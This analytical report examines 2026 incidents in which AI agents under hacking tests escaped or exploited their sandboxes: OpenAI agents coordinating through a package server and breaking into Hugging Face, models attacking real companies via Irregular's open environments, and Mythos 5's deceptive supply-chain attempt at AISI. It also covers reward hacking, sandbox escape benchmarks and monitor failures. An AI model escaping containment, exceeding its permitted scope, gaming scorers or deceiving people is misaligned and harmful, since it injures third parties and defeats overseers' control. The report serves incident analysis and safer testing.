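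Bhardwaj's preference for microVMs fits his career. According to the AI Engineer conference's page *Abhishek Bhardwaj*, he spent eight years at Google working on containers and virtualisation and helped create crosvm, a program for running virtual machines. Amazon's engineers based Firecracker on crosvm.

The Stack reported after the talk that OpenAI's approach was to use microVMs. But in the transcript, Bhardwaj only explains and recommends the design, and never says which of OpenAI's research jobs ran in microVMs. His talk is equally consistent with OpenAI using them everywhere or using them for products while running research in ordinary containers.

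According to OpenAI's later report, on 20 July, in response to the intrusion, the company required all work in its research container service to use microVMs. Some of that work had therefore not used them before, though how much is unclear. OpenAI also reports that on 9 July an agent gained full administrator rights in the "parent virtual machine" of its sandbox, so at least this test ran inside some kind of virtual machine. OpenAI doesn't say whether that machine held a single sandbox or many containers. If it held a single sandbox, the barrier between the virtual machine and the physical host may have worked as intended. If it held many containers, the agent had escaped from one and could interfere with the others.

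The package server had weaker protection. It ran in a container, and on 19 July agents that had taken over the server used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over the machine it ran on. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a comment by a specialist in Linux containers, concludes that "containers don't contain" because of such flaws. That fairly describes 19 July, but it doesn't explain how agents reached Hugging Face. They had been on the internet through the package server since 8 July, before any of them took over the virtual machine around a sandbox.

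### May: agents begin to misuse the package server

The misuse began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its container had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and left a file on the server in the process. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May more agents found these notes and added their own, so runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate were communicating through the server.

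OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing this at the time. A server that allowed downloads but not uploads would have prevented the message board even if no one was watching, because the agents used only the access that their shared login gave them. Separate logins would have helped less, because they would have made it easier to trace a note to the run that wrote it but would not have stopped the next agent from reading it.

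On 26 May agents first reached the internet through the package server, by exploiting a flaw in it. The same day, agents in an unrelated research job reached the internet through the web cache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally made public, used them to write to the site, and set up a small program there that relayed their requests to other addresses. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. The web cache had passed on requests that changed things on outside sites. A fetch-only rule like the one on METR's proxy would have blocked the uploads.

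Around this time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI therefore knew of the problem in late May. At least one team did, but OpenAI doesn't say whom that team told, and it reports no change to the package server in the following weeks.

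*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" research model to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. This model had access to the same package server and could read the messages that earlier agents had left. It later carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had suspended access to the package server after the first forbidden connection until someone had found and closed the route, training would have started later, and the new model would not have learned in an environment with an open exit.

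A weak boundary in training can teach a model to look for ways out, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds. That may be more serious than letting a single agent out. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the intrusion, it found agents that had earned rewards by getting around the limits of their environment. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and was rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the persistent model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often as training went on.

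### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test used another unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on the package server and created their own accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries the network connections of many machines to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

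They knew by then that agents which were supposed to work separately were in contact, and that the agents' traffic had spread beyond their sandboxes. They apparently did not know that the agents had administrator rights. OpenAI found evidence of that only on 5 July. They may also have let the test continue because ExploitGym requires models to hack. A port sweep that would be alarming on an office network can look like normal work in such a test, and a team could not finish the test if it stopped at every sign of hacking.

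A narrower rule would have avoided that difficulty. OpenAI could have required staff to stop any test whose agents contacted a system outside their assigned target, however harmless the contact looked. The responders had already established that this was happening. Stopping the test on 27 June would have disrupted only that test, and it would have come two days before the first confirmed case of agents running their own commands on the package server and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

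OpenAI has not explained the decision. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the staff on call misjudged the danger, followed a rule that required them to continue, or lacked the authority to stop an important test.

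OpenAI's own account is almost the only source for what its staff saw and decided in May and June. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI between them for an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Their remit did not include the training incidents in May or OpenAI's handling of the affair.

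*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report of 29 September. According to that opening, two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The reporters had seen messages, so the account of the warning is fairly credible. But the warning concerned monitoring in general, and the opening doesn't connect it to the package server or to the decision of 27 June.

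### The outage and the restart, 4 to 7 July

The test continued until the agents overloaded the package server, which stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated after an alert the next day, and this time they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised package stores and added scripts that could run commands. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline that day, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials.

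OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by early on 6 July. It had removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the parts of the server that contained the flaw, and limited the kinds of request agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. These were sensible repairs to the known damage, but the server still had access to the internet and agents under test could still send it requests, so one more unknown flaw was enough to reopen the route.

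According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Yet responders had identified a message board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in May. The people who planned the repair therefore treated the incident as a compromised server, when it involved hundreds of runs working together. If they had known more, they might have checked whether agents could still exchange messages on the rebuilt server.

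Agents soon found that they could leave messages in folder names without the login that OpenAI had withdrawn.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Its timeline shows no outside access between the rebuild and the restart, only three failed attempts on 6 July to reach external addresses through the new server. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, an agent opened a public bug-tracking page.

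Two precautions would have made a difference. OpenAI could have had the rebuilt server attacked before the restart, preferably under close watch and by the same persistent model that had helped to break the old one. It could also have restarted with a small number of agents. Instead, as Wijk and colleagues report, on 8 July it began ExploitGym experiments that launched tens of thousands of them. At that scale, many agents can exploit a gap soon after the first one finds it. A more cautious alternative was a server with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection. Building it would have delayed the tests, but no flaw in it could have given the agents a direct path out.

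### Tasks that no model had solved

Most agents that started looking for a way round the test had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use the weakness to obtain a hidden text, called the flag. Its creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. After the intrusion, OpenAI checked and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) that no model had solved in many attempts. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved.

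The comparison probably overstates how much impossibility alone contributed. An agent that hasn't solved its task keeps working after others have finished, so it has more time to come across the message board. OpenAI also found that agents took part more often when it allowed them more reasoning, and in this test it allowed some of them far more than its products do, to measure their full ability. The persistent model had also learned in training not to give up. In addition, a task that no model has solved is not necessarily impossible.

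Even so, Wijk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reading the agents' records. They found that the agents that first tried to cheat through the package server usually had an impossible task. OpenAI says the agents were looking for ready-made solutions at Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it accept a false success. This explanation fits the impossible tasks better, because they had no solutions to steal.

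The trouble in May had also started with tasks that were unsolvable, because Google Drive files and a protein database were missing. OpenAI says it tries to correct faulty tasks during training but that the number of runs makes it hard to find them all. This excuse is weaker for ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Amazon's engineers ran 500 reference solutions through their sandboxes to see which passed, and a similar check before an ExploitGym run would have identified the tasks that had no working solution.

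Removing every task that no model could yet do, though, would have made it harder to tell when a new model had become more dangerous. OpenAI could have kept only the tasks with a proven solution and let agents report a task as impossible without penalty. That would have reduced the pressure to look for other routes, but it would not have closed any of them, and an agent with a difficult but possible task can also cheat because cheating is easier.

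### The intrusion and the alert of 19 July

Two agents independently took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the second agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, even though it had full control of the machine it was running on. OpenAI mentions no alarm from the blocked attempt. An outbound request from a machine that no agent should have controlled would have been a clear warning, and someone who acted on it that night would have had about a day before the first confidential data left Hugging Face's servers.

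Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. From 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters.

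If the agents had been unable to write to the package server or read each other's messages, each would have had to find every step alone. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's results. An individual sandbox might have been strong enough to contain one agent working alone, but the shared server, besides being connected to the internet, let hundreds of agents pool what each had learned about the boundary.

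OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI describes none between 5 and 19 July. The tools checked machines and networks for suspicious behaviour. OpenAI also had a system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but until then it had applied this mainly to models that wrote code for its own staff. Before OpenAI published its full report, Keirstead told The Stack that there appeared to have been no monitoring of the environment apart from records of what the models produced, which was too strong given the two alerts. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who likewise reported that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

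The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, so this was a serious omission. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI built and tuned that system knowing what had happened. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June someone received one but let the test continue.

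The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The attacking agents had got into the company's cloud infrastructure. A different research model was also involved. It had found access material that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache and used it to regain administrator rights. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. At 15:59 they controlled the machine beneath the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

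Five and a half hours is not slow for a security team working out what an unusual alert means, but the agents worked fast enough to do most of the damage in that time. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. A pause at 12:33 would have come before the agents read the secrets and took over the machine.

At that point OpenAI still didn't know that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the reported break-in affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in.

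## Test environments run by an outside firm: Irregular and its clients

The agents that broke into Hugging Face started from sandboxes that OpenAI ran itself. In another group of incidents, which began no later than January 2026, the sandboxes belonged to Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations from Irregular's test environments. These environments had an open connection to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out.

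### Who controls what in an outside test

AI developers buy such tests partly because they don't want to rely on their own judgement alone. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors protect it against blind spots and confirming what it already believes. It offers to pay all of them, and the payment never depends on the result. Anthropic also values its partners because they build more diverse attack scenarios than it could alone. Developers can use the findings when deciding on a release. For example, after testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, Irregular concluded that they posed no significant risk as hacking tools.

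When an outside firm runs a test, the firm and the developer each control part of the isolation. The developer provides access to the model and switches off the filters that would block hacking. The testing firm provides the machines, the network and the fictional company that the model must attack. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular ran the network and so controlled whether that was true. Transcripts of the model's work and network logs would have shown that the model did have access, but Anthropic concedes that neither company reviewed them thoroughly enough.

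Testing firms also work fast. Irregular's statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* (14 August 2026) gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which the company runs thousands of simulated attacks using at least the new model and another for comparison.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a secret hidden on a target machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but access was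 available, which Anthropic blames on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched the address of a real website. It had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious case, and added in September that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

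In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. The model had not targeted this company, and after the upload it could not control who installed the package.

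In the remaining run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The break-ins relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. On 27 July Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the victims had missed the break-ins for up to three months. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, pointed out to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Anthropic found the break-ins only because it went looking, and that nobody knows how common such attacks are.

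Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate covers all the runs, whether or not they really had an open connection. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number that did, so the chance that a model with an open connection will attack someone can't be calculated from these figures.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first review had missed. Anthropic reported in September that these included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other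 incident of similar severity. Anthropic has now found four incidents in seven runs, all in environments that the same firm built.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, published in July, that the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from several points partway through the PyPI run, making it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Operators therefore can't count on a model to notice that it can reach real systems and stop.

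### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the models in the test had been told they had no internet access, and that a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the site through a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

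Meta confirmed the same week that one of its models had broken into an outside company during an Irregular test, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. That seems fair, but an open environment hardly excuses the companies that set up the test.

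Google said nothing in public until 18 September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that in one test Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target. In two other tests, it searched the web, found credentials in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* instead reports that all three companies shared names with fictional targets.

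Irregular had told Google at the end of July. A Google spokesperson said the company had made sure the three companies knew and had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google saw no need for a public announcement because, by its own assessment, the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. But Gemini had already got into the companies' systems by the time it stopped. Its training may have limited the harm, but it didn't make up for the missing boundary.

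Nobody has published a reliable total of the organisations affected. Adding up the developers' figures could count one victim twice, because the website in OpenAI's case may be the one that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. Irregular says models from several clients targeted the same domain. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't belong in the total. The Irish Times links it to Irregular, but OpenAI says the two are separate.

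### What Irregular says, and what remains in dispute

Irregular's statement focuses on one test, in which the model's task was to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in its database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and did not notice that a little-known real domain had the same name, which the firm attributes to "human oversight". The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. The model stayed inside the simulation in nearly all runs, but in a handful it tried the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

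Irregular disabled the test and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review of what models do, adding more layers of detection and forming an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It also plans to document each test's set-up with the client and to check fictional names again before every run, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular plans to publish a white paper on safe testing.

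According to Irregular, all the public disclosures stem from one issue in "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two accounts are compatible only if "issue" means the open connection, which several scenarios could have shared, in which case the name isn't the common cause. With a better name, Opus 4.7 would probably have left that company alone. But the name played no part in the upload to PyPI, and Anthropic doesn't mention it in connection with the scan of 9,000 targets. Irregular explains the name in detail but says much less about why the connection was open.

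The accounts published so far don't give enough detail to establish whether Irregular enabled internet access deliberately. Anthropic refers both to a misunderstanding between the companies and to a misconfiguration that neither knew about. Irregular writes that access was available unintentionally, but it also defends controlled internet access as sometimes necessary, because real attackers use the internet. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, based on an interview with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, likewise reports that the firm sometimes switches access on deliberately. Perhaps Irregular enabled the connection for realism while its clients assumed it was off, in which case the remedy is a written agreement on the set-up. If nobody meant the connection to be open, the remedy is to test the network before the run.

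Irregular and Anthropic also differ, to a lesser extent, over the prompts. Irregular stresses that the model had the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because a model can have the target's addresses without being forbidden to look elsewhere.

Security specialists were unimpressed with the statement. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also noted that rechecking names before each run helps only if the real domain appeared after the engineers had designed the test, and Irregular doesn't say whether it did. He argued that outsiders can't test any of Irregular's claims without dates or a way to verify the repairs. The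 Record also faults the firm for not saying whether the affected organisations had been told, although Irregular says in the version of the statement on its website that it ensured they were.

Irregular's explanation of its timing is harder to defend. It wrote on 14 August that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google, which it had informed two weeks earlier, did not comment publicly for another five weeks. On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular would not say whether any other clients were affected. The firm may have owed Google confidentiality, but its August statement gave readers the wrong impression that the list of affected developers was complete.

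Either side could have prevented the incidents. Irregular ran the network and could have closed it. Anthropic had removed the model's filters and could have asked for proof that the network was closed before allowing a run. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it had neglected outside tests most in its work on monitoring.

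Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company that made such mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulators. The developers and Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

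Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it published on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the rules, and it follows them internally too. Most of the rules address a particular failure in the incidents at Irregular or OpenAI.

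By default, a hacking test must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the only permitted connection is to the model's API. This addresses the fault that all the Irregular cases shared, which was an open internet connection. Without it, none of the models could have reached an outside organisation, whatever they concluded about their surroundings. Anthropic leaves "hardened" rather vague and doesn't ask for a separate kernel or a second, independent layer that blocks traffic. Tests that need the internet are an exception, but Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope.

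Testers must keep API keys outside the sandbox. This rule looks like a precaution, since no published account of the Irregular incidents mentions a stolen key. It is sensible because the only open connection leads to Anthropic's API, and the Claude Cowork leak had already shown that a program inside a sandbox can misuse that connection if it has a key.

Testers also have to check the configuration before every evaluation. Irregular's environments had an open connection in January and still had one in later tests, and apparently nobody tried to reach an outside address from inside before the tests began. That check takes minutes, but it can't reveal an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's package server, so Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this closely,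 with the internet off and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

The tester must confirm that each task has a solution. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model turned to the internet after it failed to reach its simulated target. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly on ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved. Checking that the target is online and the secret can be found removes one reason for a model to look elsewhere.

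Each prompt has to state the permitted targets, actions and network limits, and to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which turned out to be false and gave the model grounds to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction still applies when the network is open by mistake. Some evidence suggests the change will help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive to signs that its targets were real, so an instruction alone would be a weak barrier.

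Finally, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. It needs the scope of the exercise so that it can alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody noticed the incidents until the reviews in July and August.

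Irregular describes this kind of monitoring as difficult. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and existing tools flag the permitted ones along with the rest. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a firm should have solved this problem before it sold tests. The problem is also much smaller in a test that is supposed to be offline, where any connection to a public address breaks the rules, so a simple check of network traffic would have caught every one of these cases.

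Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning are less dependable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled them. Its live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it already knew what to look for.

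### What testing contracts leave out

Anthropic's rules set out what a tester should do, but they don't give Anthropic a right to inspect the tester's systems or records. A contract could grant that right. A commentary in SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, argues that testing contracts currently cover the individual job, with its targets, excluded systems and stop conditions, and are written on the assumption that the environment works as both sides believe. It proposes that contracts also cover the tester's infrastructure.

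Under this proposal, the tester would keep a dated record of every run, showing the environment version, the network rules in force, the targets, the model's safeguards and whether the run shared machines with other customers. The tester would have to notify a client of any serious defect in an environment that the client's tests had used, even if the defect was found in another customer's test. The client could also require the tester to check past runs and report which had used the faulty configuration.

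Anthropic's experience supports keeping a record of the network rules for each run. Anthropic had no reliable list of the runs with internet access, so it had to search the transcripts for signs of access, and the search missed a whole set of runs. A record would have identified the runs with access directly if it showed the rules actually in force, since the intended setting for all of them was offline.

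The duty to notify would have changed less in this case. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, and says it had told all the affected developers by the end of July. A contract would matter more with a slower firm, or for a small client without Google's influence.

The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts with testers treat the tester's results and the contract's terms as confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before the tester publishes. Terms like these could make it harder for a testing firm to tell the public or its other clients what went wrong in one client's test. The excerpts are only samples, so other clauses may cover security. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and the reporting of incidents.

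OpenAI also offers some testers the option that it keep no data from their tests. This presumably protects the testers' methods and independence, but it would leave the testing firm with the only complete record. OpenAI could not search its own transcripts, as Anthropic did. Its main way of finding out what had happened would be a contractual right to have past runs examined again.

Any such right depends on which records the tester has kept. SC Media warns that logs expire and that settings change without a record of which runs used them. A testing firm with three days for thousands of runs would have to save logs and settings automatically, which costs money before anything has gone wrong. The companies the models broke into would benefit only indirectly, because they had no contract with Irregular or its clients and could not require them to examine past runs.

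## The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxes and its July 2026 incident

AISI gave models open internet access on purpose, unlike Irregular's clients, who thought their tests ran offline. In July 2026, some of the models used that access against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had written sandboxing software that several other testing bodies use, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the incident.

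### The sandboxing toolkit

AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 because it had found existing sandboxes too narrow for its tests. Some could run Python code safely, for example, but did not let the agent access files or the internet.

The toolkit extends Inspect, which stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in. Because Inspect starts every exchange, code inside the sandbox has no built-in way to send commands to the machines outside. That code could still attack Inspect, perhaps with output designed to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. AISI named attacks on Inspect's own code as a future risk and said it was considering defences.

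Testers choose between three plugins. The Docker Compose plugin runs a group of containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin simulates more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin, for high-risk tests, runs the model's code in full virtual machines.

AISI's guidance rates isolation separately for tools, host and network. The technical leads and the senior person responsible for a test are meant to choose the levels together, case by case. A biology quiz needs no tools, so the strength of the sandbox hardly matters. A programming task needs to run code and install packages, but a package mirror can supply the packages. A hacking test needs many tools and a strong barrier around the host, and the team has to decide how much of the network to open. The ratings don't set an acceptable level of openness, so teams have to judge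 that themselves.

AISI says it has helped three other organisations adopt the sandboxing plugins: METR; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government; and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. A mistake in the software or the guidance could therefore affect several of the main bodies that test frontier models.

When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure. By 2026 it was examining its own platform more suspiciously. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In early July it described using frontier models to search the platform for misconfigurations.

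### How far to trust a plain container

In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios that test whether a model can break out of a container. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that succeeds is still cut off from real systems. The scenarios cover the software that manages groups of containers, the software that runs each container, and the kernel that containers share with their host.

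Models often escaped when someone had set up the container carelessly, for example by giving it more access to its host than it needed. AISI points out that such mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools, hastily built test systems and early versions of agents. The largest models also solved some of the intermediate scenarios, which required several steps or knowledge of a particular published flaw. No model solved the hardest ones, which AISI estimates would take an experienced specialist one or two hours. Every successful escape used a weakness that was already public.

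So in March, a carefully configured container with the latest security updates would probably have stopped these models from escaping. But careful configuration is difficult even for specialists. While AISI was building the benchmark, one model found a way out that the benchmark's designers had not intended.

The results also depended on how long the models could keep trying. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the success rate rose steadily each time the token limit was multiplied. In a later AISI hacking test, described below, a typical successful run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the benchmark's limit. An agent in a long training run or a well-funded test may have far more attempts at its container than the benchmark allowed. The public scenarios also use only known kinds of weakness, so they don't test whether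 a model would discover a new kind. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

In July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over the machine beneath the package server's container. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that by October, models that OpenAI had told to attack its rebuilt sandboxes had escaped even from microVMs through a series of bugs. That exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, so it doesn't show that an ordinary run is likely to break out of a microVM. Still, the benchmark's March results are no longer a safe guide to what the strongest models can do. A plain container is a poor choice for a model that can hack, particularly if nobody checks the container's settings before the run.

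### The runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI's incident happened inside virtual machines, the strongest of the toolkit's three options. The models were working on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks over many steps. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models across the two, for 122 runs in all. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open.

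In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about 21 per cent. One of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs was affected, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models were.

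These rates are far higher than the six runs in 141,006 that Anthropic found in its first review of its own tests. The two counts measure different things, since many of Anthropic's runs may never have had an open connection and AISI also counted actions that did not break into anything. AISI's affected runs were also not independent of one another. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Still, all of AISI's runs had an open connection, and Mythos 5 misused it in about one in five of its runs on those ranges.

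In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It proposed malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems.

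The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Agents had earlier left notes for one another in a similar way on OpenAI's package server. Hardened isolation rules out services that several sandboxes can write to, but once agents can reach the open internet, almost any public website can become such a service, and the tester doesn't control it.

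On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July.

AISI responded quickly, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The alarm came from general monitoring of the research systems, since AISI had no monitor for the test itself. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions at GitHub. If it had used only ordinary web connections, which the test permitted, the alarm might not have gone off.

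### Why this was granted access

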